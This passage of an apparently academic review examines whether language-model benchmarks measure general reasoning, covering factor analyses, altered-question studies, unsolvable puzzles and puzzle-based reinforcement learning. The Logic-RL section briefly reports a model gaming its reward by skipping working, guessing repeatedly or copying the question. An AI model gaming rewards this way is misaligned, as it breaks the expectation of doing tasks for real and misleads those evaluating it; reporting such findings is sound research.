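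The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found contradict the single-factor result less than they appear to. Their reasoning and comprehension factors correlated at 0.51, so a broader ability could lie behind both. The three-factor model also fitted badly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.90 is the usual minimum, which is unsurprising with only 29 language models. The number of factors also depends on which tests are included. HELM has several pure tests of next-word prediction, which formed their own factor, while the ten benchmarks that produced a single factor include no such tests.

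Haznitrama and colleagues also tested ten models on picture puzzles in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices, which are less like the usual benchmarks. The solver works out the rules of a three-by-three grid and picks the missing cell. Scores on the puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to tell whether the puzzles measure a kind of abstract reasoning that the general factor leaves out, because a correlation of 0.09 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Many of the models also misread the pictures, so the scores partly measured how well the models read images.

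### Predicting scores from a few questions

A general factor should let researchers predict how a model will do on tests it hasn't taken. Krumdick and colleagues tested this with 65 language models and 109,564 questions. They fitted a statistical model to the answers of 55 of the language models to estimate each question's difficulty and the abilities it drew on. They then chose 16 questions for each of the other ten models and used its answers to predict its accuracy on 112 tasks. The predictions were off by less than seven percentage points on average.

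Sixteen questions gave a lot of information, but the tasks were new only to the ten models. The method had already estimated how hard each task was from 55 other models. Many of the tasks were also closely related, such as the dozens of school and college subjects within MMLU. Predictions for BBH were among the least accurate, so its varied reasoning tasks fitted the common pattern less well than most.

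The main analysis also left out reasoning models. A trial with one such model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no clear loss of accuracy when it reasoned at length. That trial covered 16 tasks, with only one from BBH and none from BBEH.

### Separating ability from size

Model size is the obvious candidate for what the general factor represents, since large models do better at almost everything. Kearns examined this using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 BBH tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Penguins in a Table and Colored Objects, which both require looking up attributes in a list, correlated at 0.93, while Sports Understanding and Web of Lies correlated at only 0.11.

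As a first check, Kearns predicted each model's score on each task from its number of parameters, then correlated the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Size explains some of the agreement, but models that did better than expected for their size on one task still tended to do so on others. The largest component accounted for about 62% of the variation in the original scores and about half of the variation in the residuals.

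The thesis then builds size into the factor analysis itself, in what Kearns calls the structured capabilities model. It has three parts:

1. A transformation corrects each score for guessing and stretches the scale near its ends. If B is the score and c is the chance baseline, the new score is log[(B − c)/(1 − B)], up to rescaling. On a task with two options, 75% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.4. This allows for the way scores tend to grow with size, slowly near chance, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling.
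2. Each of five abilities equals w × log(n) + ε. Here n is the model's number of parameters, w is how fast the ability grows with size, and ε is how far the model stands above or below others of its size.
3. Each transformed task score is a weighted sum of the five abilities plus an error specific to the task.

Two models with 7 billion parameters each get the same contribution from size, so any difference in their abilities comes from ε.

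An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was only a proxy for size and disappears once the analysis includes size explicitly.

The results don't support that conclusion, because the comparison both transforms the scores and adds a size term. Kearns also analysed the transformed scores without the size term, and the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with it. So the transformation split the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. The model also allows its factors to correlate, so finding three large ones does not rule out a broader ability behind them.

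Kearns then tested how well the method predicts scores on a left-out task. For each of the 19 tasks, the method estimated every model's abilities from the other 18. It then used the bottom 80% of models on the left-out task to estimate how scores on that task depended on those abilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%.

| Basis of the prediction | Mean squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
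| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components of the other task scores | 1.473 |
| Number of parameters alone | 3.561 |

The structured model's improvement over principal components, the method used in earlier work, could easily be chance (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task, Temporal Sequences. The comparison with size alone is more informative, because size did worse than the structured model on all 19 tasks. A language model's scores on other tasks therefore contain useful information that its number of parameters does not.

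For all of these results, the leaderboard took the option letter each model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the models could not reason step by step. A factor in such scores may behave differently from one in the scores of reasoning models.

### Common causes other than reasoning

Causes other than model size could also raise all of a model's scores together. A developer with a larger budget can train for longer, on more and cleaner text, with more practice on benchmark-style questions. Models also share training data and base models. Krumdick and colleagues point out that most models on the leaderboard Kearns used are adaptations of a small set of base models, so 4,395 models amount to far fewer independent cases.

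Ilić and Gignac found fairly good evidence that near-copies of models did not create the general factor on their own. They cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 by removing those that looked too similar, and their results barely changed between that sample and two larger ones. The factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, so size explained about 29% of its variance.

Training effort is harder to rule out, because developers often keep the details secret. Burnell and colleagues found almost no correlation between their three factors and the amount of training text. But the models with known figures had all trained on between 180 and 400 billion tokens, and that narrow range could hide a strong effect.

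Someone who believes in a general reasoning ability could also accept that size and training cause the general factor but argue that it is still real. Older children reason better than younger ones, and adjusting their test scores for age would remove much of that difference from the data without showing that it was an illusion. Similarly, a larger model may score higher because its size lets it reason better.

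This reply seems right but incomplete, and it is another reason to think "illusory" is too strong. But older children also know more words and facts, so the same argument would let us call the factor general knowledge or general test-taking skill. To call it reasoning, we would need evidence of discriminant validity, which here means that scores on reasoning tests should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on knowledge tests.

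Ilić and Gignac found that reasoning tests correlated less strongly with one another than with tests of specialised knowledge. The researchers classified three tests as reasoning: GSM8K, a separate set of elementary mathematics questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene. The average correlation among these three was 0.55. Their average correlation with the three tests of specialised knowledge, which covered ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous facts, was 0.74.

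HellaSwag is a doubtful test of reasoning, but leaving it out does not reverse the result. The two mathematics tests correlated less with each other (0.62) than with the knowledge tests (0.69 on average). The researchers also planned a model with a separate reasoning factor beneath the general one, but it did not produce a usable solution. Their general factor is therefore good evidence that some models perform better than others across the board, but it gives little support to the idea that reasoning explains the difference.

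Burnell and colleagues did find a separate reasoning factor, but an odd mix of tasks loaded on it. GSM8K and two pattern-matching tests had high loadings, as one would hope, but so did TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BBQ, a test of social bias. The two tasks they had labelled as deductive reasoning had loadings of only 0.40 and 0.28. It would be strange to call this factor general reasoning when it has so little to do with deduction, though some tasks may have loaded on the wrong factor because the sample had only 29 models.

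### Which BBEH tasks improved

Factor analysis averages over many models. A comparison of two models on BBEH shows more directly how uneven an improvement can be. Kazemi and colleagues' results for GPT-4o and o3-mini (high) include these seven tasks:

| BBEH task | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | 6.5% | 90.0% | +83.5 |
| Temporal Sequences | 0.0% | 68.5% | +68.5 |
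| Word Sorting | 22.0% | 77.5% | +55.5 |
| Boolean Expressions | 22.5% | 67.0% | +44.5 |
| Zebra Puzzles | 32.0% | 67.5% | +35.5 |
| Causal Understanding | 54.0% | 54.0% | 0 |
| SARC Triples (sarcasm) | 38.5% | 24.0% | −14.5 |

If a single ability determined performance on all these tasks, a model with much more of it should do at least a little better on each one. The reasoning model did much better on counting and calendars, no better on causal judgements, and worse on SARC Triples, which tests spotting sarcasm. The drop on SARC Triples is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Assuming a model judges the three replies in each question independently, accuracy on a single reply fell from about 73% to 62%.

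Debatable official answers could explain the lack of progress on Causal Understanding and why seven quite different models scored similarly on it.

Wrong labels are a poor explanation for the SARC Triples result, however. They lower the highest score a model can reach and narrow the gap between good and bad models, but they don't normally make the better model score lower. If one label in ten were wrong, a perfect judge of sarcasm would still get 0.9³, or about 73%, of the questions right, well above either model's score. So GPT-4o was probably better at this task, or at least agreed more with the people who supplied the labels.

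Alternatively, the tasks may depend on several abilities, and o3-mini may be stronger in only some of them. Kearns's analysis offers some independent support for this, because the BBH versions of these tasks divided in a similar way. Temporal Sequences and Shuffled Objects loaded most strongly on one factor, while causal judgement, sarcasm and humour loaded most strongly on another. The models in that sample didn't write out their reasoning, so the division can't be a side effect of long written reasoning.

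Training on checkable problems would produce the same split, because a program can verify a count, a sorted list or a meeting time, but not whether a Reddit reply is sarcastic. Earlier, Burnell and colleagues found a similar trade-off with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Models with this tuning tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50).

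These two explanations are compatible, and both probably apply. Counting, sorting and scheduling all require long, accurate bookkeeping, which training on checkable problems improves. Recognizing sarcasm depends more on knowing how people talk, which such training does little to improve. o3-mini may also have less of this knowledge because, as its name suggests, OpenAI built it as a small model. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3-mini (high) extends beyond one type of puzzle but doesn't cover all the abilities that BBEH is meant to test.

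More recent total scores can't show whether scores on the softer tasks have since caught up. If Gemma 4 31B's 74.4% is a plain average, for example, the model could have reached it with no improvement over o3-mini on Causal Understanding or SARC Triples, as long as it averaged about 78% on the other 21 tasks. Krumdick and colleagues have released 65 models' answers to all 23 tasks, which would allow a proper factor analysis of BBEH. But none of those models is an explicit reasoning model, so the analysis wouldn't show how reasoning training changes the pattern.

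Given the same unevenness, the 75% factor may not extend to abilities outside the benchmarks used to find it. Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks include competition mathematics, programming, graduate-level science and command-line tasks, but none resembles a test of sarcasm or causal judgement. If reasoning training raises mathematics, code and science together, a sample that mixes reasoning models with older ones will show a very strong general factor on those benchmarks, whether or not untested abilities also improve.

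### ZebraLogic's agreement with MATH and LiveCodeBench

Lin and colleagues claim that ZebraLogic ranks models in much the same order as MATH and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. This would be evidence of convergent validity, since logic grids, mathematics and programming look very different on the surface. The claim is plausible, but different benchmarks can easily produce similar rankings.

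In the early 2025 ZebraLogic results given earlier, three reasoning models scored between 71% and 81%, and five general-purpose models scored between 13% and 36%. If another benchmark also ranked the three reasoning models on top but ordered the models within each group at random, its rank correlation with ZebraLogic would still average 0.71. If it also ranked the three Llama models by size, the average would rise to 0.82. Two benchmarks could therefore correlate strongly just because reasoning models and large models score higher on both.

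Agreement with LiveCodeBench is also weak evidence of anything specific to reasoning. In Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis, LiveCodeBench had a loading of 0.926 on the general factor, one of the highest. Multiplying two tests' loadings gives the correlation that a single factor implies, which is 0.81 between LiveCodeBench and the 2025 AIME mathematics exam, and 0.76 between LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that draws heavily on knowledge. A benchmark that correlates with LiveCodeBench may therefore measure deduction, or it may measure the same overall quality that nearly every benchmark reflects.

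Models can rank differently even on two sets of logic grid puzzles. DeepSeek R1 beat GPT-4o on ZebraLogic but lost to it on BBEH's zebra puzzles, probably because of unfinished answers. Specialised training can also change the ranking, as it did with Jeon and colleagues' small diffusion model.

A fairer test would compare models of similar size and training, and check whether scores on logic grids correlate more strongly with scores on mathematics than with scores on factual knowledge. WILD contains most of the data needed, including results on MATH, MMLU and BBEH's zebra puzzles. However, GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the collection, solved only about a third of those puzzles. Many of the smaller models probably score close to the 15.4% expected from guessing, and correlations between scores near chance mostly reflect luck.

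## What happens when the questions are altered

Researchers can give a model both the original and an altered version of a question, then check whether its answer changes only when it should. Because this compares a model with itself, it avoids much of the problem with correlations across models, which reflect size, training and other differences as well as reasoning.

### What a change to a question can reveal

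In the small puzzle about Eric, Peter and Arnold, replacing gardening with chess does not change the logic, so a drop in accuracy would point to narrow task skill. Adding a clue that Eric lives in house 1 makes the puzzle unsolvable, because the other clues place him in house 3. A model that still fills in a grid has missed the contradiction.

It is hard to change only one thing about a question. New numbers may make the arithmetic harder, and an extra sentence makes the question longer and perhaps ambiguous. Two scores can also differ by chance. If the score drops because the model had memorized the original answers, the original score was too high, and the altered score, which may still be well above zero, is the fairer measure of what the model can work out.

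### New names and numbers in school maths

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with gaps for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new versions of the 100-question test, 5,000 questions in all. They tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o1-preview.

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and accuracy fell further as the researchers added clauses. In a separate test, GSM-NoOp, they inserted a statement that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer, and scores fell by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate steps from their training data.

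They also pointed to the spread between the 50 versions. The small Google model Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini about 15. But with 100 questions per version, a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would show a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst versions by chance alone. Because the models answered without random sampling, the spread does show that particular names and numbers affected whether they succeeded, but it doesn't show anything more systematic than occasional slips.

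The drop from the original questions is better evidence, because 21 of 25 models scored lower on the new ones, which would be unlikely by chance if their results were independent. But the results weren't independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new ones, every score would tend to fall. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, used the paper as a case study in applying basic statistical tests to such results.

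Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for both problems. For each model, they fitted an equation of this form:

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b × v + c × γ

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and a is the easiness of the template, which can differ across the 100 templates. The variable v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, so b measures the effect of altering the question. The last term accounts for large numbers in the question. γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of every whole number written in digits in the question. A question containing 8 and 25 has a γ of about 2.3, and changing these to 80 and 250 raises it to about 4.3.

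Without the last term, altering the question had a statistically significant effect for only eight of the 20 models. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to match them. After adjusting for this difference, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For five of the eight, the effect was also not significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a Python function instead of worked arithmetic.

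Most of these models may still have got slightly worse, even if their drops weren't statistically significant, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a drop of a few points. But the reanalysis undermines the claim that the drop shows a lack of reasoning, since some models may have been bad at arithmetic with longer numbers.

It also leaves out GSM-NoOp, which produced by far the largest drops. Ignoring irrelevant information is part of reasoning, and the useless clues in *MultiZebraLogic* hurt o3-mini's performance in much the same way. But an added statement isn't always clearly irrelevant. If a question asks how many apples a shopkeeper can sell and mentions that three are bruised, it is sensible to subtract three.

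*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeated the tests on the leading models of 2026, using 1,000 questions from the same 100 templates. These models have saturated the benchmark. When distracting statements were added, almost all the remaining errors came where the wording was ambiguous, and the models had no trouble with statements that were clearly irrelevant. The 2024 hypothesis therefore fails as a claim about language models in general. But as the essay points out, the new scores don't establish general reasoning, because the questions need only elementary arithmetic and developers have had years to train models on similar problems.

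### Related versions of easy questions

Current models can still be inconsistent on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people would find easy, in families of four closely related versions. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

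The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and across versions of a prompt. Weaker models fell much further. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest score on this stricter measure was 18.6%, although all 12 scored at least 98.5% when one success in several tries was enough.

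Much of the fall for the best models would occur even if the changed wording had no effect. If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. A score of 85.8% is therefore roughly what occasional random errors would produce, so it is weak evidence that the models have memorised particular phrasings.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. A model that miscounts the mugs because it misreads the picture hasn't necessarily reasoned badly, which was also the difficulty with Haznitrama and colleagues' picture puzzles. The scores also probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in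 four tries.

### Famous puzzles in disguise

Logic grid puzzles allow a cleaner test than school maths because replacing the nouns doesn't change the deductions. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, did this with the Zebra puzzle and Einstein's puzzle, which are both widely available online with their solutions. Each puzzle has five houses and five attributes.

Beyer and Reed's benchmark, Mystery-Zebra, contains 4,290 puzzles. Forty of these are the two famous puzzles and 19 variants of each. Some variants only rephrase the clues in a uniform style. Others replace some or all of the five attributes, such as drinks with hobbies, or keep the attributes and replace their values, such as yellow with azure. The other 4,250 puzzles are new. They scored models on the percentage of cells filled in correctly, and random guessing gets 20% on a five-house puzzle.

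GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini solved the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly. Their accuracy fell as more of its attributes or values were changed, to near 20% when all the attributes or all the values had changed. DeepSeek R1 stayed accurate until two attributes had changed, then got worse. On the Zebra puzzle, only R1 did significantly better than guessing once more than two attributes had changed.

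The wording of the clues can't explain this, because rephrasing them without changing the nouns did not have the same effect, and most models did better on the rephrased Zebra puzzle than on the version from the internet. R1's mistakes are stronger evidence that it was remembering the published solution. In partly disguised puzzles, it filled in the untouched rows perfectly and made its errors in the disguised ones. A solver working from the clues would be unlikely to produce that pattern, because the rows of a logic grid depend on one another.

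This is strong evidence that the high scores on the originals came from memory. It is weaker evidence about whether the models could reason at all. The open models did about as well on the disguised puzzles as on new puzzles of the same size, which suggests that they could no longer rely on recall and used whatever deductive ability they had. In ZebraLogic, puzzles of this size fall in the largest size group, where GPT-4o solved only 0.5%. So a near-perfect score on Einstein's puzzle was worthless as a measure of GPT-4o's reasoning, while the ZebraLogic score, from newly generated puzzles, was roughly right. The evidence comes from only two famous puzzles, with three versions of each kind of disguise, and the newest model tested was R1.

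The new puzzles in Mystery-Zebra come in 42 sizes, with two to seven houses and one to seven attributes, and 12 levels of difficulty. The level depends on how much a clue narrows the solution, and the hardest levels include "or" clues, which ZebraLogic lacks. Across six open models, accuracy correlated at −0.70 with the number of houses, but only −0.17 with the difficulty level. Beyer and Reed conclude that size matters much more than clue type.

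The first correlation is nearly meaningless without a correction for guessing. Random guessing gets half the cells right with two houses and a seventh with seven, so a model that ignored every clue would still show a correlation of about −0.94 if all the sizes were equally common. The corrected scores support their conclusion better. With five attributes, Llama 3.3 70B's corrected accuracy falls from 78% on two houses to about 18% on five.

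### Rules that conflict with familiar language

Disguising a puzzle replaces familiar words with other familiar words. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues went further in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026). They asked models to write in invented languages whose rules contradict ordinary usage, giving them only a description of each language and no examples of correct output. The title refers to the view that language models only recombine superficial word patterns from their training text.

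The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with and without written reasoning, running each task 50 times per model. One set of tasks involved letter pairs that are rare in English. In one version, the researchers listed the pairs in the prompt but asked for a story in ordinary English. In another, they presented the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's median story in the first version and 57% in the second. If the model had only echoed the prompt, the two figures would have been similar.

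A harder task was to translate between two invented languages. In one, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark the past, present and future. In the other, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future, so a model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. The task combined about 15 such rules, and every model's output was closer to the answer key than random strings. A second translation task had about 17 rules and used mostly digits and punctuation, with no characters shared between the prompt and the answer. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the median was 0.65 for Qwen with written reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

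These results are hard to reconcile with the most extreme narrow reading, that a model only continues familiar strings of words. They are compatible with a milder one, that success may still depend on experience with the kind of task, because language models are trained extensively on following instructions and translating. The collapse on digits and punctuation might show a dependence on familiar symbols, but the task also had more rules.

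Zimmerman and colleagues also make the broader claim that "benchmark success can come without construct validity." They mean that plausible output can come from superficial patterns or from a grasp of the instruction, and that the output alone doesn't show which. That is correct, and Einstein's puzzle is a good example. They contribute a way to design questions on which these two explanations predict different answers, but their experiments don't test the validity of any benchmark. BBEH's Word Sorting uses questions of this kind when it alters the alphabet.

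### Puzzles with no solution

Every question in these tests has an answer, but *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also includes questions that have none. Its main dataset, UnsolvableQA, covers several kinds of puzzle and competition mathematics. The paper also tests models on 100 solvable and 100 unsolvable zebra puzzles, averaging the results over four attempts.

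A model that labels every puzzle unsolvable would have a 100% detection rate, so the table also includes an upper limit on false alarms. This limit is the share of solvable puzzles that a model did not solve.

| Model | Solvable puzzles solved | Unsolvable puzzles detected | Most false alarms possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-R | 94.5% | 91.0% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 65.0% | 74.0% | 35.0% |
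| GPT-5.1, low effort | 48.0% | 91.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.0% | 69.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 8.8% | 87.0% | 91.2% |

DeepSeek clearly distinguished unsolvable puzzles from solvable ones, since the share it called unsolvable was at least 85 percentage points higher among the unsolvable puzzles. Gemini and GPT-5.1 also distinguished them, with gaps of at least 39 points each. Qwen3-4B solved almost nothing, so it may not have distinguished them and could have been giving up on every puzzle. Peng and colleagues then trained it on other puzzles, with rewards for spotting impossible ones, and its detection rate rose to 87.0%. The increase might reflect better checking or a greater readiness to answer "unsolvable".

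Even for the strongest models, the ability didn't carry over well to mathematics. Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 95.0% of recent AIME problems but detected the contradiction in only 21.2% of the altered versions. DeepSeek solved 85.0% and detected 40.3%. One altered problem asks for the largest four-digit number with a certain property, which is 5694, and then for the sum of 5 and 694. The added condition is that this number and the sum, 699, leave the same remainder when divided by 7. They leave remainders of 3 and 6, so no number meets all the requirements. A solver who ignores the added condition will answer 699.

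This looks like what we would expect if the benchmarks measure narrow task skill, with models completing a familiar type of problem without checking whether it makes sense. A more charitable explanation is that exam questions nearly always have answers, so a model may treat the odd condition as a misprint, as a person might. But a general reasoner should notice a contradiction wherever it occurs, and the models, even DeepSeek, noticed contradictions more often in zebra puzzles than in mathematics.

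### Larger puzzles and "The Illusion of Thinking"

Impossible puzzles also featured, unintentionally, in the best-known dispute about altered questions. In June 2025, a team at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles became large enough. The alteration was size, with the rules unchanged. They used four puzzles:

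- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present.
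- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero on large ones. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. The researchers concluded that these models don't develop generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

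Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, objected that the test failed to separate reasoning ability from the ability to write out a long answer. At about ten tokens a move, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for the solution to a puzzle with 12 or 13 disks, so a model could not have written out a longer one even if it understood the puzzle. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always succeeded.

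The objection is right about the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 disks from their revised paper. But it doesn't explain the collapse, which began at seven or eight disks. An eight-disk solution has 255 moves and needs about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the failures came well before the token limit and suggests that the models ended their answers early. The program is also weak evidence, because a model could reproduce one of the many Tower of Hanoi programs in textbooks from memory, and Lawsen reports few trials.

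Occasional errors accumulating over many moves, as on BBEH's longer tasks, could also explain part of a sudden collapse, but not all of it. Each added disk doubles the number of moves, so a model with 99.5% accuracy per move would solve 86% of five-disk puzzles but only 28% of eight-disk ones. However, the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle almost perfectly. If errors were equally likely on each move in both puzzles, it should have failed the five-disk puzzle fairly often.

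*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without finishing.

Shojaee and colleagues also found that putting the solution method in the prompt made no difference, so discovering what to do was not the models' only difficulty. They repeated the test with Checker Jumping, in case Tower of Hanoi was unusual, and got the same result. *LEAD* (2026) refines the test by giving models the best strategy and requiring them to write the new position after each move, which separates choosing a wrong move from recording its result wrongly. Both mistakes are failures to follow and record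 steps carefully more than failures to draw new conclusions.

The River Crossing results held up less well. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the original study had marked models wrong for failing to solve those puzzles. The revised paper includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in just 11 moves.

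But not all reasoning models failed this way. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues restricted the test to solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with a two-person boat, which can carry up to three pairs across. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs. These take nearly 200 crossings, but the solver only has to repeat a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a three-person boat, because few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

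The experiments still show that the reasoning models of early 2025 became unreliable at long procedures well before they reached their token limits. Performance also varied widely between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with many pairs are rarer on the web. That would fit narrow task skill, but a simpler explanation is that Tower of Hanoi follows a fixed routine while River Crossing requires a search. The experiments don't separate these two explanations, and they don't support the larger claim of a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

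## Whether training on puzzles improves other reasoning

Altered questions test what a model can do now but not what it gained from practice, which training experiments can show. If practice on puzzles also raises scores on unrelated tests, the puzzles and the tests must depend on something in common. If it raises only the puzzle scores, a developer can get a high score on a benchmark like ZebraLogic just by training the model on puzzles.

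### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, the method that produced reasoning models. A program generates the puzzles and scores the model's attempts. The scoring can be very simple. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for using the required layout and deducted 1 for any other. They then added 2 points for a fully correct answer, or deducted 1.5 for a wrong one and 2 for a missing or unreadable one. The program doesn't score the steps, so the model has to find its own way to the answer. It may also find ways to earn points without reasoning. Under early versions of the rules, the model skipped the working, guessed repeatedly or copied out the question, so the researchers tightened the layout rules to prevent this.

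Generated puzzles suit this method because a program can produce any number of them at any difficulty, as ZebraLogic's does. Difficulty matters because a model that fails every attempt gets nearly the same score each time, so the training has no better attempt to reinforce.

### From knights and knaves to competition mathematics

Xie's team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

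The training puzzles had three to seven people. After training, average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-person puzzles, which were larger than any in training, it rose from 1% to 67%. The small model averaged higher than DeepSeek R1 (81%) and o1 (42%). Practice on just a few thousand puzzles had made the score useless for comparing general ability. Practice had the same effect in the case of the small diffusion model that outscored GPT-5.4 on logic grids.

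Xie and colleagues also checked whether the model had memorised its training puzzles. They changed one person's statement or the order of the statements, and counted how often the model failed the altered version of a puzzle it had solved. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new puzzles with little or no increase in these failures. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions raised accuracy only slightly, and the failures increased quickly. The model trained by reinforcement learning therefore seems to have learned a method, though this test covers only knights and knaves puzzles.

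The model's scores on competition mathematics also rose, by 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and by 38% on problems from the easier AMC. These are relative gains, so a 125% rise could mean going from 4% to 9% or from 20% to 45%, which would be far more impressive. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model developed abstract problem-solving schemata instead of relying on pattern matching within one domain. The gains suggest that something transferred, but they don't show what it was.

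### Which puzzles help

In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of one model on each of seven kinds of puzzle and another copy on all seven kinds, then tested every copy on seven mathematics benchmarks. The puzzles included nonograms, in which the solver shades cells to match counts given for each row and column, and cryptarithms, in which letters stand for digits in a sum.

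| Training puzzles | Average on seven maths tests | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.51% | – |
| Zebra puzzles | 43.95% | −0.56 |
| Sudoku | 44.89% | +0.38 |
| Cryptarithms | 44.98% | +0.47 |
| Magic squares | 45.16% | +0.65 |
| Whether a graph is connected | 45.26% | +0.75 |
| Knights and knaves | 45.75% | +1.24 |
| Nonograms | 46.82% | +2.31 |
| All seven | 48.17% | +3.66 |

Zebra puzzles were the only puzzles that lowered the average score when used for training. Wong and colleagues suggest this is because rules of thumb about positions don't carry over to mathematics. But the average gives a 30-question AIME paper the same weight as tests with thousands of questions, and the zebra-trained model got one fewer AIME question right. That question accounts for most of the 0.56-point drop, so the result is better read as no detectable transfer than as harm.

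The gain from training on all seven puzzles has the same weakness, since it comes from three small tests. The percentages imply two more correct answers out of 30 on AIME, three more out of 40 on AMC, and 13 more out of 91 on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Scores rose by less than a point on MATH and fell on the other three tests. If every question counted equally, the gain would shrink from 3.66 points to about 0.6. The rise on the Chinese exam is about two standard errors, so it may be real, but it should be replicated.

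Some losses were more consistent than the gains. All eight trained models scored below the untrained one on Minerva-MATH, a set of university-level problems, and none beat it on OlympiadBench. The knights-and-knaves model also did not improve on AMC, where Xie's model had gained 38%. This shows that the transfer isn't dependable, but it isn't a failed replication, because the two studies used different versions of AMC and may have started from different models.

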